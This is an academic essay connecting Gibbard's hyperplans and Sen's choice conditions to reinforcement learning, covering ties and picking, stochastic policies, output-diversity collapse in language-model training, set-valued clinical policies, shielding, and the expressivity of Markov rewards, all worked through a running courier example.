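Suppose there are finitely many acts and every menu can occur. Then permissions come from a ranking with ties exactly when they satisfy alpha and beta. They come from pairwise comparisons, where each menu permits the acts that no other act on it beats, exactly when they satisfy alpha and gamma. Each of the courier's three two-act menus has three possible permitted sets, and the full menu has seven, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 ways to fill in her permissions.

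| Source of the permissions | Ways to fill them in |
|---|---|
| Any non-empty set from each menu | 189 |
| Comparisons between pairs of acts | 25 |
| A strict partial order, which allows incomparable acts | 19 |
| A ranking with ties | 13 |

The courier who accepts anything worth at least 8 satisfies alpha and beta, because we can rank all the acts that meet her standard equal first and the others below them in order of value. The courier who never sells satisfies them too, since we can rank selling last. Each courier's permissions come from a ranking, though not the ranking by value.

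Permitting incomparable acts can violate beta. If the courier with the medicine can only go Left without a tip or go Right, she permits both. If we add the option of going Left with a tip, she still permits Right but no longer permits Left without the tip. The satisficer who ignores differences smaller than 1 also violates beta. She permits acts worth 8.1 and 7.3 when these are her only options, but if we add one worth 9, she still permits the act worth 8.1 and no longer permits the one worth 7.3.

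Sen pointed out that good manners can lead someone to violate alpha. Suppose the courier likes biscuits but thinks it rude to take the largest on the plate. Offered a small one and a medium one, she permits herself only the small one. If her host adds a large one, she permits herself the medium one.

Permissions that respect several people's opinions can violate gamma. De Bock considers a rule that permits an option if it is unbeaten in at least one of several orderings, which might belong to different members of a group. Suppose two dispatchers rate three routes. The first gives them 10, 0 and 4, and the second gives them 0, 10 and 4. When only the third route and one of the others are open, one dispatcher prefers the third, so the rule permits it. When all three are open, neither dispatcher puts the third first, so the rule forbids it. Comparing the routes in pairs can't reproduce this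 result.

Gibbard's definition imposes none of Sen's conditions and allows all 189 ways of filling in the permissions. Gibbard also requires a plan to permit the same acts on occasions the agent can't tell apart, but this makes no difference here because the courier can see which roads are closed.

It is unclear how to apply Sen's conditions to a hyperplan. Gibbard's alternatives are maximally specific, so taking the medium biscuit when it is the largest may not be the same act as taking it when there is a larger one. If no act appears on two menus, no hyperplan can violate alpha. To use the conditions, we first have to decide which acts on different occasions count as the same, and that depends partly on what matters in choosing between them.

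Some menus may also be impossible. Sauerwald, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Axiomatics of Restricted Choices by Linear Orders of Sets*, point out that many theorems about choice assume every menu is available, and that a relation between alternatives can't always produce a choice when the menus or the possible choices are restricted. In one example, a shopper wants pretzels and nachos, but the supermarket sells nachos only in a bundle with dips and chillies. A hyperplan covers every possible occasion, but if people can always stand still, the courier never has to choose between Left and Right alone on any of them.

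Gibbard seems right not to build the conditions into hyperplans, because hyperplans have to represent any coherent view about what to do, and the courier who leaves the largest biscuit isn't contradicting herself. Someone who thinks all permissions should come from a ranking can defend that as a view about how to live, but other people can coherently reject it.

### Permission without indifference

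Incomparable acts also bear on the link between permission and indifference in *Thinking How to Live*. Gibbard illustrates the link with Buridan's ass, which starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to choose one over the other. A wiser ass would choose one bale without ruling out the other, and wouldn't disagree with an indifferent ass that chose the other.

Yalcin was surprised by the link and suspects that Gibbard wanted it for his account of when people with different views about what to do count as disagreeing.

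The satisficer, like the courier who prefers the left road for its view, permits acts she isn't indifferent between. The courier with the medicine doesn't prefer either delivery, but she isn't indifferent either, because if she were, the tip would decide between them. The courier who refuses to sell is a problem for the idea that people reject an act because they prefer another. She might much rather have the money, so her reason for rejecting selling isn't that she prefers to deliver, at least in the ordinary sense of "prefer". Gibbard could say that she must prefer delivering in some broader sense, since she forbids selling. But then preferring to deliver would just mean forbidding selling, so it couldn't explain why she forbids it.

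In his 2022 replies, Gibbard uses a distinction between choosing and picking to explain permission without preference. People pick when they regard more than one alternative as fully eligible. Alternatives can all be eligible without being equally good. For example, an ass that had no idea how to compare hay with oats could still pick one and eat.

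## Ties and choice by chance

Buridan's ass can't start on both bales at once. A value function can give the bales equal values and a hyperplan can permit eating either, but neither determines which one the ass eats. Gibbard's wiser ass, which takes one bale out of indifference, permits eating either one before it starts and still does while it is eating.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking" in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). People pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, whereas choosing means deciding for reasons. The standard example is a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans. She has reasons to buy soup, and perhaps tomato soup, but no reason to take one can of it rather than the next. Ullmann-Margalit thinks such cases are everywhere, and that modern commercial life would be much harder if people tried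 to choose every time.

The shopper could toss a coin, but she would still have to pick which can goes with heads. Picking also doesn't have to be random. Someone who habitually takes the leftmost can is still picking, even if her choice is predictable.

Gibbard uses "picking" more broadly, without requiring strict indifference, so the courier with the medicine also picks. Yalcin lets preferences decide between permitted acts, but his account still needs picking, because nobody prefers one of two identical cans to the other.

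### Stepping off with the left foot

Picking causes trouble for the idea that thinking what one ought to do is a kind of planning. Yalcin imagines that he plans to walk over to a couch and sit down. He has to start with one foot or the other, and he decides on the left. His objection has three premises:

1. He decided to step off with his left foot.
2. He didn't think he ought to step off with his left foot, because the right would have done just as well.
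3. If deciding to do something were the same state of mind as thinking one ought to do it, he couldn't have decided on the left foot without thinking he ought to use it.

So deciding what to do and judging what one ought to do are different states of mind.

People rarely think about their feet, so we could doubt the first premise in that case. The courier's case is clearer. She may study the map, see that the roads are equally good, and write "left" in her log. She has certainly decided, and she still thinks the right-hand road is okay.

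A hyperplan can permit both feet, but Yalcin objects that a single set of hyperplans would have to represent both what the courier permits and what she has decided. The hyperplan L permits only Left, and B permits both roads. If she leaves open only B, the model represents her as permitting both roads, but not as having decided on Left. If she leaves open only L, the model wrongly represents her as forbidding Right. If she leaves open both, it wrongly represents her as undecided about Right. Yalcin concludes that we need one set for her normative judgments and another for her decisions.

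Gibbard's *Reply to Critics* (2006) introduces the term "strategy" for a hyperplan that permits only one act in each situation. The courier's plan permits both roads, and her strategy is to go left. The plan and the strategy are compatible as long as the strategy always selects an act the plan permits. She can switch her strategy from Left to Right without changing her mind about what is okay, but switching to Wait would require her either to change her mind or to act against her own view.

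This describes her situation well, but I don't think it answers the objection. A strategy is a hyperplan, and this one forbids Right. If adopting a hyperplan means forbidding oneself whatever it forbids, a courier who adopts the strategy forbids herself the right road. We can avoid this only by saying that she adopts the strategy in a different way from the plan, because she *permits* herself what the plan permits and *intends* to do what the strategy selects. But then permitting and intending are two different states of mind, as Yalcin said.

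In his 2022 reply, Gibbard more or less accepts this. He uses "planning" only for choosing, so planning ends once the agent has settled what to permit and what to forbid, and picking comes afterwards. He agrees that if "planning" means the whole process of deciding, it includes something that isn't part of normative judgment. He also says that we should call an act "the thing to do" only when it isn't tied with others. The courier can therefore take the left road without thinking that going left is the thing to do.

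After this concession, Gibbard can no longer simply say that thinking what one ought to do is thinking what to do. Yalcin points out that the slogan was ambiguous anyway. "The house is to be cleaned" can be a prediction, but said to a housekeeper it is an instruction. "Thinking what to do" can likewise mean deciding which act to perform or thinking what ought to be done. Only the first meaning could explain "ought" without already relying on the idea of what ought to be done. Gibbard now has to rely on his account of permitting, which explains it by its role in coming to act. This account connects judgment with behaviour more loosely, because it leaves open which of several permitted acts the agent will do.

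Picking can also create new reasons. Suppose the courier picks Left and then phones house A to say she is on her way. The next occasion has the phone call in its history, and a hyperplan can require Left there even though it permitted both roads a minute earlier.

### Probabilities on tied acts

In reinforcement learning, a stochastic policy can leave the selection open. The courier's policy might give Left and Right a probability of one half each. These probabilities do not necessarily record a tie, and the acts with positive probability are not necessarily the permitted ones.

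If she goes Left with probability *x* and Right otherwise, her expected return is 9x + 9(1 − x) = 9, whatever *x* is. Every mixture of the two roads is therefore optimal. More generally, the value of a state under a policy is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only if the smaller ones have zero weight. So a stochastic policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it gives positive probability only to best acts.

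If we know that a policy is optimal, we can infer that any act it gives a positive probability is one of the best. An act with zero probability may also be one of the best, because "always Left" is optimal even when Left and Right are tied. The size of a positive probability doesn't measure how good the act is. A courier who goes left 99% of the time may think no better of the left road than a courier who tosses a coin does.

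The same arithmetic explains why randomising has a poor reputation in decision theory. If the value of tossing a coin is the average of the values of its possible results, it can't be greater than the value of the better result. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2021) describes a persuasive argument from Bayesian decision theory that randomising is legitimate essentially only for breaking ties.

### Probabilities on acts that are not permitted

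Many stochastic policies in practice are not optimal and aren't meant to be. A common formula is the softmax. The error-prone courier followed it with the temperature, a positive number τ (tau), set to 1:

π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all the acts *b* available in the state. At the fork the values are 9, 9 and 8.1, which give these probabilities:

| Temperature | Left | Right | Wait |
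|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.169 |
| 0.1 | 0.49997 | 0.49997 | 0.00006 |

The exponential function is never zero, so every act has some chance of being chosen at every temperature. A positive probability therefore doesn't show that an act is permitted. At temperature 1, the courier waits about one time in six, although a hyperplan that permits only the best acts forbids waiting. Her return from the fork falls from 9 to about 8.82, assuming that she always delivers once she reaches a house.

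Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve this. A 5% cut-off would count waiting as permitted at the two higher temperatures and forbidden at the lowest, even though the values are the same in all three rows. If there were a thousand equally good roads, each would have a probability of about 0.1%, so none would count as permitted.

The meaning of the probabilities depends on why someone used the formula. The error-prone courier's probabilities describe her mistakes, and an act clearly isn't permitted just because she might do it by mistake. An engineer may instead want the agent to explore, because it can't learn what waiting is worth without trying it. This case is harder, because a hyperplan could also permit a new courier to wait once to find out what happens. But that permission depends on what she might learn and could lapse once she knows, whereas the softmax courier at a fixed temperature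 goes on waiting one time in six forever.

Probabilities can also reflect where training started. Engineers who train language models often add a penalty for moving away from the model's initial policy, π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this combined objective, in which R is the reward for an output *y* and β is the strength of the penalty:

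π∗(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose we treat the courier's fork as a single choice with rewards 9, 9 and 8.1, and set β to 1. If she initially waited 60% of the time and took each road 20% of the time, the best policy has her wait 38% of the time and take each road 31% of the time, so waiting is still her most likely act even though it has the lowest reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that an optimum of this kind gives every act some probability, if the initial policy did, and that it concentrates on the best acts as the temperature approaches zero.

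### When only a mixture will do

In games, the exact probabilities can matter. Suppose a robber is waiting on one of the two roads. If he and the courier are both on the left road, he always catches her and takes the parcel. The right road is wider, so he catches her there only half the time.

| Courier's act | Robber on the left road | Robber on the right road |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 9 |
| Right | 9 | 4.5 |

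Assume the robber can work out her policy but can't predict the roll of a die. If she always goes left, he waits there and she gets 0. If she always goes right, she gets 4.5. If she tosses a fair coin, he waits on the left road and she gets 4.5 on average. But if she goes left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3, she gets 6 on average wherever he waits, and no other policy guarantees as much.

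In equilibrium the robber waits on the left road a third of the time, which makes each road worth 6 to her, so her probabilities don't rank the roads. An old puzzle is why she should use the die at all if she is sure that he is mixing in this way, since every policy that leaves the fork at once is then worth 6.

The best argument for using the die is that the robber may work out what she has decided. If she settled on Left and thought he would realise it, she would want to go right instead, and vice versa. The one-third mixture is the only policy she would not want to change if she expected him to know it. Even so, once she is sure what his probabilities are, she has no positive reason to stick to it. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers several ways to justify choosing at random and concludes that it is hard to make sense of the practice without facing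 difficult consequences.

Randomising can also help when there is no opponent. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver who is going home along a motorway and needs the second exit. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

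A deterministic policy has to give the same act at both exits. If he always exits, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he always continues, he gets 1. Now let him continue with probability *x* each time, independently. He reaches the second exit and takes it with probability x(1 − x), and he misses both with probability x², so his expected payoff is

4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x²

This is highest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

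| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 3/4 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 |

Randomizing afresh at each exit can do better than any deterministic policy. To get home, the driver must continue once and then exit, which no deterministic policy does but a randomized one sometimes will. A single coin toss before he set out would not help. It could only select "always exit" or "always continue", so its value would be an average of theirs, between 0 and 1.

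### Making a die roll into an act

If the only acts are Exit and Continue, no hyperplan can require the driver's best policy, which is to randomise with a probability of 2/3. The two exits are subjectively equivalent, so Gibbard's rule about occasions the agent can't tell apart gives them the same permitted set. That set could be {Exit}, which leads to a payoff of 0, or {Continue}, which leads to a payoff of 1. It could also be {Exit, Continue}, which permits the driver to randomise but equally permits him to exit every time.

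A set of permitted acts doesn't include probabilities, so the chance must come from something else. Suppose there is a die in the car, and rolling it is one of the driver's alternatives. A hyperplan can then require him to roll it. After rolling, he is on a new occasion, on which he can see the number. The hyperplan can require him to continue if the number is one to four and to exit if it is five or six. Each of these instructions requires a single act, and together they produce the stochastic policy.

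The second instruction matters as much as the first. If the hyperplan required a roll and then permitted either act, the driver could roll a three and exit anyway. Likewise, the courier's die doesn't protect her if she feels free to ignore it and the robber can predict when she will.

The driver needs to roll unless he can already see something random, such as the number plate of a passing car. The chance is then part of the occasion, and the hyperplan can make his act depend on it.

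Alternatively, we could count "continue with probability 2/3" as an act, and do the same for every other probability between 0 and 1. A hyperplan could then require that act, and it would contain the same information as the stochastic policy. But Gibbard's alternatives are acts open to the agent, and it is doubtful that a person without a randomizing device can continue with a probability of exactly 2/3. People can pick without a device, but not with reliable probabilities. This way of listing the acts seems natural for a computer with a random number generator.

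### Chance as a substitute for memory

The driver would have no use for a die if he could remember passing an exit. Icard argues that this is typical. He finds only two compelling reasons to randomise. The first, which he calls banal, is that someone who is unsure what to do should take the best-looking option they know of, which sometimes involves randomising. The second is that a chance device provably helps an agent with a finite memory, even one that is ideal in every other way and can work out the best course of action without effort.

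For example, the courier might have two parcels, one for each house. She earns 10 for each delivery, and each delivery takes her back to the fork. A second visit to the same house takes just as long and earns nothing. At the fork, she can't remember where she has been.

| What she does at the fork | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always goes left | 9 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 15.1 |
| Remembers, and goes to the other house | 16.3 |

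If she always goes left, she never reaches house B. If she flips a coin on each trip, she delivers one parcel on the first trip and has an even chance of delivering the other on each later trip. This gives her most of the benefit of remembering a single fact.

The result that a deterministic Markov policy can do as well as any other assumes that the agent can see the state. Here the state includes which house has its parcel, which the courier can't see from the fork, so the result doesn't apply. An agent who could see everything that matters would need chance only to break ties, unless an opponent was trying to predict its acts.

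### How training breaks ties

A language model is a stochastic policy over text, and engineers now use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. These problems often have several acceptable answers, or several correct ways to reach one. Training tends to narrow the model to a few of them, even when they all earn the same reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. They study a learner that repeatedly makes small changes to a softmax policy in whatever direction most increases expected reward. Let p_i be the probability of outcome *i*, and let its advantage, a_i, be the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. For any two outcomes *i* and *j*, the learner changes the ratio of their probabilities at this rate:

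d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose the courier learns in this way at the fork, again with rewards of 9, 9 and 8.1. While she sometimes waits, her average reward is below 9, so both roads have the same positive advantage. But the formula multiplies each advantage by the probability of the outcome, so the road she already takes more often gets the bigger boost. If she starts with a slight habit of going left, the equation has these results:

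| Stage of learning | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| When waiting has fallen to 1% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| When waiting has fallen to 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

She is learning not to wait, and as a side effect she stops taking the right road. If she had never waited, both advantages would have been zero and the ratio would have stayed at five to three. The ratio would also have stayed constant if she had started with equal probabilities, although random variation in training would soon have made them unequal.

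Sinha and colleagues say that this narrowing is inevitable under expected return, and that a penalty for leaving the initial policy only opposes it. This seems to understate the penalty's effect. In the formula for the best penalised policy, equal rewards multiply the initial probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio at the optimum is still five to three, though training may not reach that optimum.

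The narrowing is large in practice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks the variety of language models' answers through successive stages of training, using 15 tasks and 16 answers to each prompt. One measure is the effective number of different answers, which would be 3 if a model gave three different answers equally often. It fell from about 3.4 before this training to about 1.8 at the end. On a set of school mathematics problems it ended at 1.3, so 16 answers were hardly more varied than one. In one series of models, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the original variety on those problems. But in another series, most of the loss came earlier, when the models learned to imitate worked examples.

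Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, measured variety only among correct solutions with valid reasoning, so that a fall could not just mean that a model makes fewer kinds of mistake. They trained two models on 8,000 problems with six reinforcement learning methods and grouped the correct solutions by strategy. The effective number of correct strategies fell in every trained model for which they could report a result. They add that training concentrates probability but does not remove any strategy, since a softmax policy still gives each one some chance.

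Learning values instead of probabilities avoids some of the problem. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares the two approaches on planning tasks where a model must find a path through a network. Training the policy directly reduced the diversity of its paths. Q-learning, which estimates action values, raised the scores of all the valid next steps. We should expect this, because the optimal value of going right doesn't depend on how often the courier goes right.

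Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which cancels the advantage of outcomes that are already likely. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards. For the courier, that means 34% for each road and 31% for waiting. The method preserves the tie between the roads, but it gives almost as much probability to waiting, which is not one of the best acts.

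Another approach is to train the model to give several answers at once. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) compares 30 answers from a model trained to give one at a time with 30 from a model trained to give three per response. The first set contained about 4 different answers on average and the second about 8, and more of the answers in the second set were correct. A response with several answers is closer to a hyperplan than a single answer is, because it offers a set and leaves the choice to someone else. But the number of acts a hyperplan permits can vary from one occasion to the next, while a model that always lists three answers will do so even when only one is acceptable.

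## Judging acts one at a time or policies as wholes

A hyperplan sorts the acts on each occasion separately. An agent who obeys it on every occasion never does anything forbidden, but this guarantees that her policy as a whole is acceptable only under certain conditions.

When the permitted acts are exactly the best ones and the discount factor is below 1, every policy that takes only permitted acts is optimal. This is because the optimal values are the only solution of Bellman's equation for such a policy.

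If there is no discount (γ = 1), delivering later is as good as delivering now. Left, Right and Wait then all have an optimal value of 10, so a hyperplan that permits the best acts permits all three. But a courier who waits on every visit earns 0. We can't identify a visit on which she went wrong, because after each wait she could still have earned 10. The earlier argument fails here because Bellman's equation for always waiting reduces to the value of the fork being equal to itself, which is true of 10 as well as 0.

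If we forbade waiting after a certain number of visits, the number would be arbitrary. Without discounting, a courier who waits a hundred times and then delivers loses nothing by waiting, so a rule against the hundredth wait would forbid a harmless act.

With discounting, each wait lowers the courier's return, but the problem recurs if she also permits acts that are nearly best. Suppose γ is 0.9 and she permits any act within 1 of the best. Waiting falls short of the best by only 0.9, so she permits it. If she waits *k* times and then leaves and delivers, her return is 9 × 0.9ᵏ.

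| Waits before leaving | Return from the fork |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 5.31 |
| 10 | 3.14 |
| 20 | 1.09 |
| Forever | 0 |

Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, prove an identity that shows how such losses add up. They take the average shortfall of the agent's acts, giving later steps less weight according to the discount factor. Then

v∗ − v_π = average shortfall / (1 − γ)

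A courier who waits forever has a shortfall of 0.9 at every step, so her total loss is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is everything she could have earned. To be sure of losing no more than 1 in total, she can permit only acts within 0.1 of the best, which rules out waiting.

Si and Wei divide each shortfall into a part due to removing good acts from the permitted set and a part due to choosing badly from what remains. The courier's set contains both of the best acts, so her whole loss comes from choosing badly.

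### Sets of acts with a guarantee

A medical decision system that names one treatment at each stage leaves little room for the doctor's judgment. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, therefore propose policies that give a non-empty set of acts for each state and let the user choose. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, call these set-valued policies. A set-valued policy has the form of a hyperplan for a single decision problem.

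The system can't know how the user will choose, so Milani Fard and Pineau evaluate a set-valued policy Π by its worst case:

v_Π(s) = min over *a* in Π(s) of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v_Π(s′) ]

This is Bellman's optimality equation with a minimum over the permitted acts instead of a maximum over all acts. They call Π acceptable at tolerance ε if v_Π(s) is at least (1 − ε)v∗(s) in every state. If the courier is permitted to wait, the worst she can do is wait forever, so any set that contains Wait gives the fork a value of 0. She must therefore forbid waiting at every tolerance below 100%.

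This makes what is permitted on one occasion depend on what is permitted on others. Suppose the courier can stop for coffee once at the fork and once at the house, and each stop takes one step. Her tolerance is 15%, so the worst case from the fork must be at least 0.85 × 9 = 7.65. One stop leaves her with 8.1, while two leave her with 7.29, so she can permit either stop but not both. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example, in which two set-valued policies are each acceptable but the policy that permits everything that either of them permits is not.

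So there may be no single most permissive policy. They look for one that permits the most acts in total, and both of their methods can take time exponential in the size of the problem. They also define a cautious rule that always gives a unique answer. It permits an act only if the act would stay within the tolerance even if the user's later choices used up the full tolerance. This is strict, because it limits an act's shortfall to at most ε/(1 − ε) times its immediate reward. Neither coffee stop has an immediate reward, so the rule forbids both.

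They applied the search to a trial of treatments for depression with more than 4,000 patients and 19 treatments. For the mildest group at the second stage, a tolerance of zero allowed one treatment and a tolerance of 2% allowed four. They also tested such hints on people playing a game in which players had ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as possible. For "marriage", players reached 1.94 such pages on their own and the computer reached 1.88. Players who saw the computer's permitted words highlighted reached 2.63. The hints gave a statistically significant improvement for three of the four target words with enough data. For the fourth, the computer did clearly worse than the players, so its hints were less useful.

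Tang and colleagues permit an act if its *worst-case* value, given the whole set-valued policy, is within the tolerance. They reject the simpler rule of permitting every act whose optimal action value is within the tolerance, because optimal action values assume that the user will choose perfectly from then on, when she may go on choosing the worst permitted act. Their definition is circular, and in the courier example it has no solution. Suppose the tolerance is 15% and the courier's policy forbids waiting. Then the fork is worth 9 and a single wait is worth 8.1, so the rule permits waiting. But once the policy permits waiting, the fork has a worst-case value of 0, so the rule forbids waiting.

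Tang and colleagues prove that their rule has exactly one solution if the agent can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. In the coffee example, we find it by working backwards from the end. Permitting the stop at the house uses up the tolerance, so the rule forbids the stop at the fork. For problems with loops, they suggest adding information such as the visit number to the state. The courier can then permit waiting on her first visit and forbid it afterwards, as a hyperplan already can, which gives a worst case of 8.1.

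They tested the methods on a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into water. For tolerances below 4%, the shortcut exceeded the tolerance and gained only slightly more choice. The cautious rule found no alternatives. Their own rule found several routes and stayed within the tolerance.

They then used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, where the choice was among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. At a tolerance of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one recommended treatment. The estimated value of the recommendations was about 3% or 8% below the best policy's, depending on the estimation method. The guarantee doesn't cover this problem, since deaths have negative rewards. Oddly, in some states, very high doses of both treatments came out as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. The physician among the researchers thought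 these patients might be so ill that neither treatment made much difference. This result is at least a good reason to leave the final choice to a doctor.

A worst-case guarantee may be too pessimistic about doctors. According to *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), the value of a set of treatments depends jointly on the set and on how the decision-maker chooses from it, which past prescriptions may help to predict. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) measured people's choices directly, using a wildfire-fighting game with 1,600 players. An AI system removed some of the options at each step, keeping the acts whose scores, with a small random boost, were close to the highest score. This resembles the shortcut that Tang and colleagues reject, but Straitouri and colleagues tuned the tolerance by measuring the total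 reward that people earned. Players with the system did about 30% better than players without it, and more than 2% better than the AI alone. These results support narrowing people's choices, though they don't guarantee anything about a player who picks badly every time.

### Never and eventually

For some aims, permitting acts one at a time works. Suppose we ask only that the courier never dump a parcel. We can then forbid Dump at both houses and permit every other act. The policies that obey this rule are exactly the acceptable ones.

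Computer scientists call this a safety aim, because it requires only that something bad never happen. The same method works in a game against an opponent. First we find the positions from which the agent can avoid the bad states whatever the opponent does. Then we forbid every move that leaves this region. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, credit Bernet and colleagues with the result that this rule permits all the winning strategies and no others. An agent who loses must at some point have made a move that left the region, which the rule forbids. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that this most permissive strategy is unique and needs no memory, and that the time to compute it grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of acts.

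The aim that the courier should eventually deliver is different, because after any number of waits she can wait once more and still deliver. A rule that permits every acceptable policy must therefore permit waiting after every possible history, so it also permits waiting forever. Memory doesn't help, because no finite series of waits makes delivery impossible.

One remedy is to permit less by setting a limit, although any such limit forbids some policies that would have succeeded. For example, "Deliver within ten steps" is a safety aim, since a courier who breaks it does so at a definite step. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) describes how Bernet and colleagues similarly turned games with eventual goals into safety games. The resulting strategy allows everything that a winning strategy without memory might do, but not every winning strategy. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive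 Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) mentions another version, which covers strategies that go round a losing loop at most twice.

The other remedy is to add a condition on the whole course of events. Anand and colleagues do this with what they call live groups. For the courier, the condition would be that if she visits the fork infinitely often, she must take Left or Right infinitely often. Either road ends her visits, so in effect she must not wait forever. This condition captures the aim exactly, but it doesn't permit or forbid any single act.

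Engineers meet the same difference in shielding, which keeps a learning agent safe by blocking or replacing some of its acts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as any function from states to sets of acts. If the agent chooses an act outside the set, it is replaced with one from the set. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes the risk of each act in each state and, at every step of training, gives the agent a list marking each act as allowed or not. In a test world with lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early and broke the safety rule only a few times. An agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

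A shield of this kind would never make the courier leave the fork. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, extend shielding to goals that must eventually be reached. Each time the agent passes up a chance to make progress, their shield raises the probability of the acts that would make progress. Suppose the courier's own policy is to wait 80% of the time, and the shield adds 0.1 to the weight of each road for every wait. Her chance of leaving is 20% on the first visit and 60% after five waits in a row. The shield also removes any act whose probability has fallen to a set threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it removes waiting after 75 waits.

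They prove that the shielded agent achieves the goal if it starts from a state where that is possible. Making the settings small enough also keeps its behaviour over any fixed number of steps as close as we like to the original policy's. The shield doesn't need to identify which wait was the wrong one, but it does need probabilities and a count of past waits, so a set of permitted acts for each state couldn't replace it.

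### Two rooms

Counting and deadlines help because the courier's waits all occur one after another. In a harder case, an agent makes only one choice. A coin toss determines whether she enters room A or room B, where she turns left or right. The acceptable policies are "left in both rooms" and "right in both rooms".

We might care about this pattern for reasons of fairness. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two applications an official will receive, and the two applicants have equally good claims. She could fairly have a policy of granting whichever application she receives, or of refusing whichever she receives. But a policy of granting the first applicant's request and refusing the second's would be unfair, even though she will see only one of them.

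A hyperplan that allows "left in both" must permit Left in A and Left in B. If it also allows "right in both", it must permit Right in each room too. It then permits every act in both rooms, so an agent who follows either mixed policy, going left in one room and right in the other, does nothing forbidden.

Rewards don't help either. Let V(Left, Right) be the expected return for turning left in A and right in B, and similarly for the other policies. Each return is a weighted sum of one reward from room A and one from room B, plus anything the agent earns regardless of her turns. The weights are the same for all four policies because they depend only on the coin and the discount factor. Therefore

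V(Left, Left) + V(Right, Right) = V(Left, Right) + V(Right, Left)

since each side contains all four rewards once, with the same weights. If both acceptable policies were better than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward on states and acts can separate them. The proof works for any discount factor and for a biased coin.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of specifying a task by a set of acceptable policies. They asked when a reward could make exactly those policies optimal from the starting state. They gave an example of a set for which no reward can do this. It has the opposite pattern, in which the agent must turn left in one state and right in the other, and it fails for the same reason.

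They also considered a looser standard, under which acceptable policies need not be equally good as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. Suppose every policy is acceptable except turning right in both rooms. With a reward of 1 for each left turn, a fair coin and no discounting, the four policies earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so any cut-off between 0 and 0.5 separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable one. A hyperplan can't express this set, because if it permits turning right in each room, it also permits the policy of turning right in both.

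With four policies, there are 15 non-empty sets that somebody might find acceptable.

| What determines the acceptable policies | Sets it can express |
|---|---|
| The permitted acts in each room | 9 |
| Having the highest expected return | 9 |
| Having an expected return above a cut-off | 13 |
| A list of policies | 15 |

The two sets that even a cut-off can't express are the two matching policies and the two mixed ones.

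Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three acts. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward could express. The proportion that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise.

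The first two rows of the table agree for a general reason. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it comes from a non-empty set of permitted acts in each state. A policy belongs to the set if it takes only permitted acts. In other words, the tasks we can set by asking an agent to maximise a reward are exactly those we can set with a hyperplan for its decision problem. (This assumes discounting, as the courier who waits forever shows.)

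Using more than one reward removes the limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. With a fair coin, two rewards are enough for the two rooms. The first gives +1 for Left in A and −1 for Left in B, and the second does the reverse. We call a policy acceptable if neither expected total is negative. The matching policies have totals of zero, while each mixed policy has one negative total. But the agent can't test a single act against these totals without knowing what she would do in the other room.

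Abel and colleagues give another example, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them, since both earn the same from the start state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) replies that policies with the same distribution of outcomes should count as interchangeable. A hyperplan can separate the two policies, since it also covers unreached states.

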